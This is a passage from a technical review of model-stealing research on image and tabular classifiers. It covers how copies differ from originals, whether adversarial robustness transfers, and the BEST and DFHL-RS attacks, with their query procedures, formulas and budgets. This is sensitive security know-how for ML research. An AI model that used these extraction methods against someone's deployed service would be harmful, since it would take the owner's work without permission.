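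Accuracy and fidelity both limit discrepancy. Two copies that each agree with the original on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 10%. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each copy may differ from the original on a different 5% of people. With 20 copies, every person could get an answer from at least one copy that differs from the original's.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, applied these measures to stolen models. Their datasets covered three prediction tasks from US census data (income, employment and whether someone has moved house), three kinds of medical image, and the sentiment of financial news. For each dataset they trained one original model and copied it with two attacks. Knockoff Nets adapts its choice of queries as it goes, while the other, simpler attack trains on the probabilities returned for a fixed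 set of inputs. They then generated variants of each copy by dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. They sampled 5,000 variants, or 500 for the text task, at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

On ACSIncome, which asks whether a person earns more than $50,000, the Knockoff Nets variants agreed with the original on more than 91% of people. At dropout rates up to 3%, discrepancy across the two attacks was 8% to 10%, so a thief could change the decision for up to about one person in ten by swapping one high-fidelity copy for another. The corresponding discrepancy was 3.8% to 5% for predicting employment and close to zero for predicting whether someone moved house. On chest X-rays, where fidelity stayed near 96%, discrepancy stayed below 4.4%.

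Ambiguity was much higher, reaching 74% on income and 100% on moving house at the same low dropout rates. But ambiguity can be high even when any two variants are almost identical. If 5,000 variants each reversed a different 0.02% of decisions, ambiguity would be 100%. Discrepancy is therefore the more useful measure for someone who will deploy one copy.

Baltz and colleagues also compared how the variants treated white and Black people. Two of their measures were statistical parity, the gap between the groups in the share who get a positive prediction, and equal opportunity, the same gap among people whose true label is positive. Both differed between variants with similar fidelity, so a copy can match the original overall and still distribute its errors differently between groups. The effect was clear on the income task. The evidence on the other tasks is less settled because the paper's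 results section reports strong variation for employment and little for moving house, while its discussion names moving house, not employment, as the task with strong variation.

All the variants come from a single copy per attack and dataset, so they do not represent what separate thieves would produce. Baltz and colleagues argue that the full set of near-equal copies is probably wider. But a thief has no reason to run a copy with parts switched off, so the figures show how much high-fidelity copies can vary, not how much stolen models vary in practice. The retraining experiment by Jagielski and colleagues does not have this problem, yet its copies still differed from the original on about 7% of ordinary test images.

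Baltz and colleagues did not measure robustness and list it as an open question. Hsu and colleagues come closer by testing small decision trees of nearly equal accuracy, although these were trained on true labels instead of a model's answers. They computed adversarial examples against the best tree and tried them on the others. Trees whose ordinary predictions resembled the best tree's tended to fail on the same examples, while trees that differed more tended to answer correctly. The trees that answered correctly are not necessarily more robust, because an attacker who targeted them directly could look for different examples.

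## Whether ordinary copying transfers robustness

Two groups copied robust image classifiers by querying them with ordinary images and came to opposite conclusions. *Careful What You Wish For*, by Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, reported in 2022 that robustness transfers to the copy. In 2023 Li and colleagues found that hardly any of it does. Their copy classified about 74% of clean test images correctly, but only about 2% under attack. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the two groups tested their copies.

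### The two experiments

Khaled and colleagues trained original models on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained some in the ordinary way and others on adversarial examples as well. They then used Knockoff Nets to copy each model, sending it up to 50,000 unrelated images and training the copy on the probabilities it returned. They sent pictures of clothing to the digit classifiers and shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, to the others. Copies of the robust originals did better on adversarial examples than copies of the ordinary ones, and Khaled and colleagues judged the copies of the robust models to be as robust as their originals.

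Li and colleagues copied a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. It had 82.9% clean accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. To copy it, they used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from outside its training set and received only hard labels. They sent these images in each of 200 training rounds, with central cropping, random flips and rotations, and added noise, for a total of a million queries. The copy had 74.1% clean accuracy, 81.6% fidelity and 1.9% robust accuracy.

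Soft labels raised clean accuracy to 75.8% but lowered robust accuracy to 0.4%. The choice of attack does not explain the disagreement either, because Li and colleagues also tried Knockoff Nets with hard labels, and that copy's robust accuracy was close to zero. They repeated the basic attack with other architectures and another form of adversarial training. In 11 such pairings of original and copy on CIFAR-10, the hard-label copies had robust accuracy between 0.5% and 5.4%.

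### Attacks aimed at the original

Khaled and colleagues say in their discussion that their test examples were crafted to fool the original model. If so, they measured whether attacks on the original also fool the copy, whereas someone trying to fool the copy would craft examples against the copy itself.

The two-feature example from the previous section shows how much these measurements can differ. The original outputs sign(x₁) and ignores x₂, so an attack computed on it changes only x₁, from 1 to 0.7. The copy outputs sign(x₁ + 20·x₂). On the altered input, this sum is 0.7 + 2 = 2.7, so the copy still answers correctly. It scores 100% on examples made to attack the original, although its robust accuracy is zero.

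Testing a copy with adversarial examples made against the original can make a poor copy look more robust. Jagielski and colleagues note that adversarial examples transfer more readily between similar models, so a copy that resembles the original less may resist more of them. Khaled and colleagues used a different architecture for their CIFAR-10 and SVHN copies, copying ResNet-34 originals into VGG-16. *Army of Thieves* (2023) measured transfer in the other direction, from copies to a ResNet-34 original. Transfer was low for several copies with a different architecture, even though those copies had high accuracy and high agreement with the original.

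Khaled and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. They trained their copies on images unlike the original's training data, so examples made to fool the original were less effective against the copies. But this difference in training data would explain the result even if the copies had no robustness. Some robustness may still have transferred, since copies of robust originals scored higher than copies of ordinary originals with the same architecture, but measuring how much would require attacking the copies directly.

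The originals may also have had less robustness to pass on. Khaled and colleagues made a set of adversarial examples beforehand, added them to the training data and retrained the model. Mądry and colleagues' method generates new adversarial examples against the current model for every batch. A model trained on a fixed set can learn to resist those examples and remain vulnerable to new ones made against its updated weights.

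The clean accuracies are another reason to doubt that the retrained originals would have withstood a strong attack. Robust models usually lose some clean accuracy, though the loss may be smaller on SVHN's house numbers than on CIFAR-10. The retrained originals lost none, reaching 96.3% to 96.5% on SVHN compared with 96.1% for the ordinary original.

### Distillation on clean images

Engineers run much the same experiment when they compress their own robust models by distillation. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained copies using only the original model's soft labels for clean CIFAR-10 images. The original, a ResNet-18, had 44.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A ResNet-18 copy had 40.1% robust accuracy, and a copy with the smaller MobileNetV2 architecture had 38.2%. When the original had ordinary training, every copy scored 0.0%,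 so the robustness must have come from the original and not from distillation itself.

This contradicts the view, which Li and colleagues take from earlier studies, that clean samples alone are not enough to train a robust model. But the result was weaker in other tests. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled two larger WideResNet originals into MobileNetV2, and these copies kept only 5.5% and 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the copy kept 1.3%.

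Shao, Yi and colleagues had similar trouble in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) with a loss that weighted the original model's answers and the true labels equally. The table compares the clean-image results. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. Li and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, and the others used PGD. The ImageNet test allowed a change of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 1/255.

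| Experiment | Original and copy | Clean accuracy: original, copy | Robust accuracy: original, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hard labels | ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 82.9%, 74.1% | 47.9%, 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, soft labels | ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 82.9%, 75.8% | 47.9%, 0.4% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 76.5%, 76.1% | 44.5%, 40.1% |
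| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 76.5%, 76.9% | 44.5%, 38.2% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, MobileNetV2 | 84.4%, 92.5% | 45.8%, 5.5% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet (TRADES), MobileNetV2 | 84.9%, 85.6% | 56.6%, 21.7% |
| Shao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, half true labels | WideResNet (TRADES), MobileNetV2 | 84.9%, 92.6% | 56.7%, 6.0% |
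| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, MobileNetV2 | 59.9%, 25.5% | 28.4%, 1.3% |
| Shao and colleagues, ImageNet, half true labels | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 63.1%, 66.3% | 59.4%, 1.5% |

The three copies whose clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original's kept between 38% and 90% of its robust accuracy. None of the others kept more than 12%. Some of those were much less accurate than their originals and had plainly failed to imitate them. Others were more accurate, but they had also failed to imitate their originals, since a copy with 92.5% clean accuracy must disagree with an 84.4% accurate original on at least 8% of test images. Such a copy may be right where the original is wrong because it relies on features that an attacker can easily reverse, as in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues analysed. Nine results from different set-ups cannot establish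 a rule, but higher clean accuracy than a robust original is a reason to suspect that the copy has lost robustness.

Training on true labels as well as the original's answers seems to make copies more accurate but less robust. When Goldblum and colleagues gave true labels 5% of the weight in the loss on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 25.5% to 75.9% and robust accuracy fell from 1.3% to 0.02%. A copier who mixes in correct labels to improve the copy could therefore lose whatever robustness the original's answers would have passed on.

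It remains unclear why Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18 copy kept so much more robustness than the soft-label copy Li and colleagues made with the same architecture, because neither experiment isolates the effects of the differences between them. Goldblum and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 training set, while Li and colleagues had 5,000 other images. Goldblum and colleagues also divided both models' raw scores by 30 before turning them into probabilities. This makes the probabilities more even, so the copy has to match the original's ranking of the unlikely classes too. A thief could do the same with a service that returns precise probabilities, because their logarithms give the raw scores up to a constant.

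### Partial transfer

A copy can inherit robustness to small changes to an image but have almost none at the usual limit. Shao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 copy with an ordinarily trained MobileNetV2. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, the copy scored 42.7% and the ordinary model 7.4%. The scores were 12.6% and 0.0% at 4/255, and 6.0% and 0.0% at 8/255. On ImageNet, the copy had no such advantage, scoring 1.5% at a change of 0.003, while an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 2.0%.

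Shao and colleagues also derived a bound that helps explain these losses. Write L_O and L_C for the losses of the original and the copy on an image with its correct label. For any change δ of size at most r,

$$|L_C(x+\delta)-L_O(x+\delta)| \le \gamma_C+\gamma_O+L_C(x)+L_O(x)+r\,\|\nabla L_C(x)-\nabla L_O(x)\|$$

γ measures how far a model's loss departs from a straight-line prediction within distance r of x. Training on clean images directly reduces only the copy's loss at x. It does not require the copy to be smooth around x or its loss to slope the same way as the original's.

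Copying on clean images still transfers some of the original model's smoothness. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at r = 4/255, γ was 12.4 for the ordinary MobileNetV2 and 6.0 for the copy. The copy's mismatch in slope with the original was also about half as large, at 2.0 compared with 4.1 for the ordinary model. Distillation that trains the copy on altered images lowered γ further, to 1.3.

The copy's capacity may also matter. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied copies that do train on altered images and found that a more robust original can still produce a less robust copy. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 robust models using six methods and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified. The count was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. A large original can therefore be confident about images that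 a small copy cannot learn to classify robustly.

Their theory explains why that confidence does harm. In a two-class problem, suppose the original gives the correct class probability p, and let z be the copy's score in favour of that class. The copy's loss is

$$p\,\log(1+e^{-z})+(1-p)\,\log(1+e^{z})$$

At z = 0, where the copy favours neither class, the slope of this loss is ½ − p. If the original also favours neither class, the slope is zero and training does not change the copy. If p is close to 1, training keeps raising the copy's score. A copy that cannot use the robust feature then memorises noise in the image, which eventually outweighs the robust features it has learned. Lee and Chung proved this for a two-layer network and found matching behaviour in real image classifiers. They did not study copying on clean images, but the same mismatch might be one reason why so little robustness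 transferred from the WideResNet originals in the table to MobileNetV2.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) suggests that the original need not process adversarial images for robustness to transfer. The paper uses the original's internal features to help train copies with provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 2/255, features from clean images worked better than features from adversarial ones, and the original's robustness was a key requirement. However, a thief who sees only a service's answers does not have those features.

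### How to test a copy's robustness

Testers should attack a copy with full access to its weights, computing each adversarial example from the copy's own gradients. Even if the copy's operator keeps the weights secret, a test without them can only show that attackers who lack the weights would struggle. Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Yuan and colleagues tested a robust CIFAR-10 model that scored 57.0% under the one-step FGSM attack, 51.3% under 20-step PGD and 47.9% under AutoAttack.

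A white-box attack can fail even when the network it targets is not robust. In defensive distillation, an owner trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first one with the same architecture. Goldblum and colleagues recount that the method's apparent protection against adversarial examples came from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead an attacker to the adversarial examples that still exist near the original input. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with stronger attacks. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites later research that treats adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as a way to pass it on.

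This history is relevant because Khaled and colleagues liken their result to defensive distillation, and a copy also trains on another model's softened answers. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks, designed around whatever might be obstructing the standard ones. If gradients look useless, for example, they can try attacks that use only the copy's answers. Goldblum and colleagues' controls offer some reassurance, since copies of an ordinary original scored 0.0% under PGD. However, they did not report AutoAttack results for the copies that kept about 40%, so a stronger attack might lower that figure.

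Adversarial examples made for the original model remain useful as an extra check. An image should count as correctly classified only if the copy withstands every attack, including transferred ones. Adding attacks can then only lower the measured robust accuracy. If transferred examples fool the copy more often than direct white-box attacks of the same size, the direct attacks are probably not working well.

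To show that robustness came from the original, the tester also needs two comparison models with the copy's architecture, one trained on the same images with true labels and one copied from an ordinary original. Testing at several sizes of change also helps, because the CIFAR-10 copy that Shao and colleagues made looks almost worthless at 8/255 but has a large advantage over an ordinary model at 1/255. The results for Li and colleagues' copies also depend on the limit set on the attacker. Their hard-label copy scored 28.0% under 100-step PGD when the attacker could change an image by a total Euclidean distance of 0.5, instead of changing every pixel by up to 8/255.

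### Whether robust models are easier to copy

Khaled and colleagues also reported that an attacker needs fewer queries to copy an adversarially trained model to a given accuracy. This claim concerns clean accuracy and fidelity, so the problem with their robustness test doesn't affect it. With 15,000 queries on SVHN, the copy of the ordinary original reached 57.2% accuracy and the best copy of a PGD-trained original reached 65.4%. With 50,000 queries, copies of the same two originals reached 84.3% and 85.7%.

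Their SVHN results appear to contain an error. The rows for FGSM and PGD training at ε = 0.03 have identical accuracy and fidelity figures, to two decimal places, at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries. Two different originals are very unlikely to produce that by chance, so these entries should be disregarded. The pattern holds without them. At 15,000 queries, copies of the other six robust originals reached between 61.1% and 65.4%, all better than the copy of the ordinary original. At 50,000 queries, they reached between 84.1% and 86.8%, and one was slightly worse than the copy of the ordinary original. The table gives one figure per setting, with no range over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

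There are two plausible reasons for an advantage. Adversarial training tends to smooth the boundaries between classes, and a copier needs fewer points to trace a smooth boundary than a jagged one. It also makes a model less confident, and a less confident answer can be more informative. If a classifier gives an image of a house number a 70% probability of being "7" and 20% of being "1", the copier learns which classes lie nearby, whereas 99.9% for "7" adds little to the label alone.

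Li and colleagues instead argue that uncertain answers are harder to learn from directly, which they use to explain why soft labels made their copies less robust. In their basic attack, soft labels raised fidelity only from 81.6% to 82.2%. This small gain is only weak evidence against the idea that a robust model's probabilities are especially informative, because they did not report the same comparison for an ordinary original. If confidence were the main reason for the advantage, the advantage should shrink when the service returns only hard labels, but Khaled and colleagues tested only soft labels.

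Khaled and colleagues added the adversarial examples to the existing data, so the retrained originals also had more training images than the ordinary one. Extra training on altered images might smooth a model even if it did little for worst-case robustness. Testing an original trained on the same number of randomly altered images would help separate these effects, as would testing originals with full adversarial training.

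*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library that can run adversarial training and model extraction in the same framework, built to study how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. Earlier research suggested that model size, dataset size and distance to the decision boundary affect such interactions, but Waheed and colleagues note that these factors have not yet been comprehensively evaluated.

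## Attacks designed to copy robustness

Copies made with ordinary queries usually keep little of a robust model's resistance to adversarial perturbations at the standard limit of 8/255. A copier who wants more can alter images adversarially before querying the original model with them, or make an ordinary copy and then adversarially train it. Li and colleagues tested both methods before proposing their own attack, BEST (Boundary Entropy Searching Thief).

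### The two obvious strategies

As in the previous section, the original model had 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the attacks used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and hard labels. Every copy started from a network that somebody else had trained in the ordinary way on Tiny-ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs.

The copier can query with adversarial examples by computing them against the current copy, getting the original model's labels for them and training the copy on those labels. The method of Papernot and colleagues works roughly this way, with a single step per image. After 200 rounds, it produced a copy with 64.0% clean accuracy and 12.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 74.1% and 1.9% for ordinary queries. CloudLeak, which generates all its adversarial examples once at the start, did no better on robustness than ordinary queries.

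Stronger adversarial examples gave more robustness at first. Li and colleagues adapted Goldblum and colleagues' distillation method, ARD, to use only hard labels and the copier's 5,000 images. Its best copy reached 27.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this had fallen to 18.4% by the last round. In this decline, called robust overfitting, the copy keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new images. The problem is severe when there are few training images.

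Copying a model and then adversarially training the copy has the same two weaknesses. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The robust accuracy figures are for 20-step PGD because Li and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for this strategy.

| Method | Most robust round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 58.7%, 5.3% | 74.1%, 3.2% |
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 64.2%, 16.5% | 64.0%, 13.2% |
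| ARD with hard labels | 57.8%, 30.0% | 51.9%, 19.4% |
| Ordinary queries, then adversarial training | 63.5%, 30.4% | 68.6%, 23.4% |
| Papernot and colleagues' method, then adversarial training | 62.0%, 32.9% | 68.0%, 24.6% |
| BEST | 71.2%, 29.9% | 71.5%, 29.8% |
| Original, for comparison | 82.9%, 51.6% | |

In the last round, BEST has higher clean accuracy and robustness than copying followed by adversarial training, as Li and colleagues conclude. In the most robust round, however, both versions of the simpler strategy were slightly more robust than BEST. A copier could find that round by having the original model label some held-out images and testing the copy on them during training. BEST's remaining advantages are eight or nine points of clean accuracy and not having to decide when to stop. The trade-off is the same on CIFAR-100, where Papernot and colleagues' method followed by adversarial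 training reached 36.5% clean and 15.5% robust accuracy at its best, compared with 44.4% and 14.3% for BEST.

### How BEST works

BEST queries the original with images that the copy cannot classify. Let p_k(x) be the probability that a model with K classes gives to class k for an image x. Li and colleagues call x a δ-uncertain example for that model if

$$\max_k p_k(x) - \min_k p_k(x) \le \delta$$

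With three classes and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the highest and lowest differ by 0.3, so the image is a 0.3-uncertain example. Every image is a 1-uncertain example, and δ = 0 means that the model gives every class the same probability. The copier wants δ as small as possible, because a model is usually least certain near the boundaries between its classes.

The attack solves two minimisation problems, one inside the other. For a starting image x, an original O and a copy Ô with probabilities p_k,

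$$\min_{\hat{O}} \; L\big(\hat{O}, x^*, O(x^*)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad x^* = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[\max_k p_k(x') - \min_k p_k(x')\big]$$

The inner problem finds the most uncertain image near x, and the outer one trains the copy to give the original's answer there. In practice, the copier takes a batch of 128 images, varies them at random as in the ordinary attack, and then takes ten steps of size α = 2/255 towards uncertainty:

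$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \, \mathrm{KL}(p(x^{t}) \,\|\, Y))\big)$$

Y is the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 1/K. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Π keeps the image within 8/255 of its starting point. All the gradients come from the copy, so this stage needs no queries. The copier then sends the finished images to the original, receives one hard label for each, and updates the copy before starting the next batch.

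The two-feature example from earlier shows why this can make a copy robust. The original outputs sign(x₁), the fragile copy outputs sign(x₁ + 20·x₂), and an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.3. Starting from the ordinary input (1, 0.1), the copier lowers both features equally until they reach the copy's decision boundary, at about (0.86, −0.04). The original outputs +1 there, so the copier has to reduce the copy's weight on x₂ from 20. If the next copy uses a weight of 10, the same search reaches its boundary at about (0.82, −0.08). The original outputs +1 there too, so the weight has to fall further. Once it is below 3.5, the attacker can no longer reach the boundary from this input, so the copy is robust there.

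A full-strength adversarial example at (0.7, −0.2) would have achieved this with one query, so uncertain examples are not always more efficient. Li and colleagues argue that uncertain examples are better for photographs because an adversarial example contains features that strongly indicate one class. They say that training on such features lowers clean accuracy and causes robust overfitting. The figures in the table fit this explanation, but other differences between the methods could also account for them.

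### What BEST copied

After 200 rounds, the copy had 71.5% clean accuracy, 82.3% fidelity and 29.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It kept 86% of the original's clean accuracy and 61% of its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the original had 56.6% clean accuracy and 24.8% robust accuracy, and the copy had 44.8% and 13.1%.

The copy's architecture made a moderate difference. A larger WideResNet copy of the same CIFAR-10 original reached 73.4% clean and 30.7% robust accuracy, while a MobileNetV2 copy reached 68.7% and 23.9%. Choosing a more robust original did not make the copy more robust. Among ResNet-18 copies, the most robust came from a ResNet-18 original with 47.9% robust accuracy, and the least robust, at 25.2%, came from a WideResNet original with 50.9%.

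Engineers who distil their own models have the same difficulty. Lee and Chung's *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) distilled a range of robust models into a ResNet-18 with six methods. It classes a teacher as ineffective if the average result is more than three points below the 46.46% that a ResNet-18 reaches with TRADES, without a teacher. One of the ineffective teachers was a CIFAR-10 model with 73.7% robust accuracy. A thief who copies the most robust service could therefore end up with a worse model than one who copies a less robust competitor.

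BEST's performance depends largely on the copier's resources. The next table shows how the most robust copy changed when Li and colleagues varied them.

| Copier's resources | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up: 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 71.2% | 29.2% |
| No pre-trained starting network | 60.8% | 20.7% |
| No random cropping, flipping, rotation or noise | 65.5% | 21.0% |
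| 5,000 STL-10 images instead | 63.5% | 22.3% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-100 images instead | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 5,000 SVHN images instead | 40.4% | 15.1% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 and 5,000 STL-10 images | 74.5% | 33.5% |

STL-10's photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, while SVHN's images of house numbers are the least similar of the three substitutes. Starting from the pre-trained network added 8.5 points of robust accuracy even though that network was not robust itself, presumably because the copy did not have to learn basic visual features from only 5,000 images.

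The copies were most robust after about 100 rounds, or 500,000 queries, which is half of a full run. Li and colleagues also tried a shorter schedule of 400,000 queries, which lowered robust accuracy from 29.2% to 26.4% and clean accuracy from 71.2% to 68.5%. They describe this loss as not significant.

### Copying robustness without any images

Li and colleagues also considered data-free attacks, in which the copier has no photographs and generates the images instead, and found that existing techniques did not copy robustness well. Yuan and colleagues then designed a data-free attack to copy robustness, the Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing attack (DFHL-RS), in which the copier sees only hard labels.

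Each of the 300 rounds has two stages. In the first, the copier draws 256 random vectors z and 256 random target classes, and a generator network turns each vector into an image. The copier then adjusts both the vectors and the generator so that the images fall into their target classes. Ideally the original would judge this, but hard labels provide no gradients to learn from, so the current copy takes its place. The copier minimises

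$$L_{\text{gen}} = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \log a_k$$

L_cls is the copy's classification loss on the target classes, and a_k is the average probability the copy gives to class k across the batch. The second term is smallest when all classes are equally common, which prevents the generator from producing only a few kinds of image. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 3.

Images fitted too closely to the copy might be meaningless as inputs to the original. The copier therefore makes only ten adjustments per round on CIFAR-10, softens the target labels, and randomly crops and flips the images. This stage uses no queries to the original. The finished batch is stored in a memory bank with all earlier batches, because a copy trained only on the newest images would lose what it had learned from the older ones.

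In the second stage, the copier updates the copy 500 times. For each update, it draws 256 images from the memory bank, alters them to make the copy uncertain, has the original model label them, and trains the copy on those labels. By the end, the bank holds 76,800 images and the copier has sent 38.4 million queries, an average of 500 per stored image.

### High-entropy examples

Yuan and colleagues replaced uncertain examples with what they call high-entropy examples. Entropy measures how spread out the copy's probabilities are:

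$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when the copy is certain of one class, log 2 when two classes are equally likely and the others impossible, and log K when all K classes are equally likely. The copier takes ten steps that increase it:

$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x H(p(x^{t}))\big)$$

This formula has no projection Π, so the image can move as far as the steps take it. With α = 0.03, a pixel can change by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. A thief doesn't need to keep the images looking natural, because they don't have to fool anyone.

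According to Yuan and colleagues, the uniform target in BEST moves images towards the point where all the classes meet, while maximising entropy can move them anywhere along a boundary, such as the one between cats and dogs. When they trained a small network on four clusters of points in a plane, the uncertain examples gathered at the meeting point and the high-entropy ones spread out along the boundaries.

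But as both papers write BEST's objective, it is the same as entropy up to a constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(p)$$

Minimising this divergence therefore maximises entropy, and the two formulas differ only in how far they let the image move. The difference in the plane could arise if the software computed the divergence in the other direction, KL(Y‖p), which heavily penalises any class to which the copy assigns a probability near zero.

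An experiment with MobileNetV2 copies suggests that dropping the limit matters more than changing the objective. High-entropy examples, which have no limit, gave 50.1% clean accuracy and 19.0% robust accuracy under PGD. BEST's objective without the limit gave 48.3% and 18.3%. Entropy with the limit gave 48.9% and 15.9%, close to the 48.8% and 14.9% from uncertain examples.

### What DFHL-RS copied

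On CIFAR-10, the original had 82.6% clean accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The copy, also a ResNet-18, had 77.9% and 39.5%, so it kept 82% of the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the original had 56.8% clean accuracy and 26.8% robust accuracy, and the copy had 51.9% and 19.3%.

Yuan and colleagues also ran BEST and got a copy with 67.3% clean accuracy, about four points below Li and colleagues' figure. Under 100-step PGD, this copy scored 27.3% and the DFHL-RS copy 39.9%. DFHL-RS uses 38 times as many queries as a full run of BEST in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison does not show that generated images are better than real ones. Oliynyk and colleagues' warning about comparing attacks across different settings applies here too.

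Halving the number of queries to 19.2 million lowered the copy's clean and robust accuracy, by amounts that depended on how the queries were cut. With batches of half the size, the copy scored 75.8% on clean accuracy and 36.4% on robust accuracy. With half as many updates per round, it scored 74.1% and 35.2%, and with half as many rounds, 73.8% and 34.7%. Yuan and colleagues describe the loss as about 2 points of clean accuracy and 3 of robust accuracy, but that was the loss with smaller batches, the mildest of the three cases.

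Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of generator adjustments per round from 3 to 20, robust accuracy was 37.6%, 37.7%, 39.5%, 36.6% and 37.6%, with no clear trend. Their main reported result, 39.5%, is the highest of the five, so someone repeating the attack might get a copy a point or two less robust. Removing single components, such as the diversity term or the softened labels, lowered robust accuracy by about one point each, which is less than the spread across those five results.

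Again, more robust originals did not produce more robust copies. The most robust original, a WideResNet with 56.6% robust accuracy, produced a ResNet-18 copy with 38.1%. When the copy's architecture varied instead, the copy's robust accuracy ranged from 33.2% for MobileNetV2 to 40.3% for a WideResNet.

### How much of the robustness comes from the original

BEST closely resembles adversarial training. Both alter each training image over several steps, using the current model's gradients, and then train on the result. BEST differs mainly in altering images to make the model uncertain instead of wrong, and in querying the original for a new label afterward. *BulletTrain* (2021), a method for reducing the computation needed for robust training, is based on the observation that only a small fraction of examples, those near the decision boundary, help robustness. The copy's robustness could therefore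 come entirely from the copier's choice of training images instead of from the original.

Li and colleagues tested this by running BEST against an ordinary ResNet-18. The copy inherited the original's clean accuracy and its lack of robustness to PGD. Uncertain examples evidently don't make a copy robust unless a robust model labels them, so the other copies' robustness came from their originals' answers. Yuan and colleagues attacked only robust originals, so DFHL-RS has no equivalent test.

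Someone with the same images might have done as well without the original. The closest available comparison is the ordinary copy with adversarial training added, which used the original's answers but did not need the original to be robust. It reached 30.4% under PGD in its most robust round, against 29.9% for BEST. With 5,000 suitable photographs, then, BEST took no more robustness from the original than a copier could have produced with adversarial training. The original did improve clean accuracy at that level of robustness.

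The labels may not help much either. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, trained copies of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on part of its own training data, using the original's probabilities, its hard labels or the true labels. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases, and the copies did not learn faster from the original's answers. Shafran and colleagues concluded that for an attacker with good data, the original mostly just supplies labels, but they did not measure robustness. Testing whether their conclusion extends to robustness would require adversarially training a model on Li and colleagues' 5,000 images, with true labels and the same pre-trained start. Li and colleagues did not report this comparison.

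The original model contributes more when the copier has poor images. Yuan and colleagues compared four ways of using the same images, first with half of the CIFAR-100 test set and then with generated images. In the adversarial training row, the original model labels each image once, and the copier assumes that the label still holds for the altered image. In the other rows, the original model labels the altered image. All the copies are ResNet-18s, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

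| Method | 5,000 CIFAR-100 images (PGD) | Generated images (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the original's labels | 34.2%, 22.6% | 36.2%, 11.4% |
| Queries with adversarial examples | 34.8%, 20.3% | 67.8%, 27.9% |
| Queries with uncertain examples | 44.0%, 15.8% | 74.2%, 34.4% |
| Queries with high-entropy examples | 49.4%, 19.6% | 77.9%, 39.5% |

With generated images, the copier's own adversarial training produced a poor model, with a robust accuracy of 11.4%. Querying the original model about the altered images raised this to between 27.9% and 39.5%. A plausible reason is that many generated images are ambiguous, so a small change often alters the correct label, and only the original can supply the new label. This result can fairly be called "stealing", because someone with no photographs and no original to query could not have trained a useful classifier.

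The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. Adversarial training produced the most robust copy, and relabelling the adversarial examples made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues prefer high-entropy examples because they gave the best average of clean and robust accuracy, 34.5% compared with 28.4% for adversarial training. That average weights the two equally. Someone copying a face recogniser for payments might prefer adversarial training for its 22.6% robust accuracy, although a model that classifies only about a third of ordinary photographs correctly would be of little use.

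### Costs compared with training a robust model

Neither attack saves the thief the computation that robust training requires. On one V100 graphics card, a round of BEST over 5,000 images took Li and colleagues 19 seconds with a ResNet-18 copy, not counting network delays, while a round of adversarial training on the same number of images took 17 seconds. Li and colleagues point out that copying a robust WideResNet into a ResNet-18 is much faster than training the WideResNet, which takes 80 seconds per round, but this is because the ResNet-18 is smaller.

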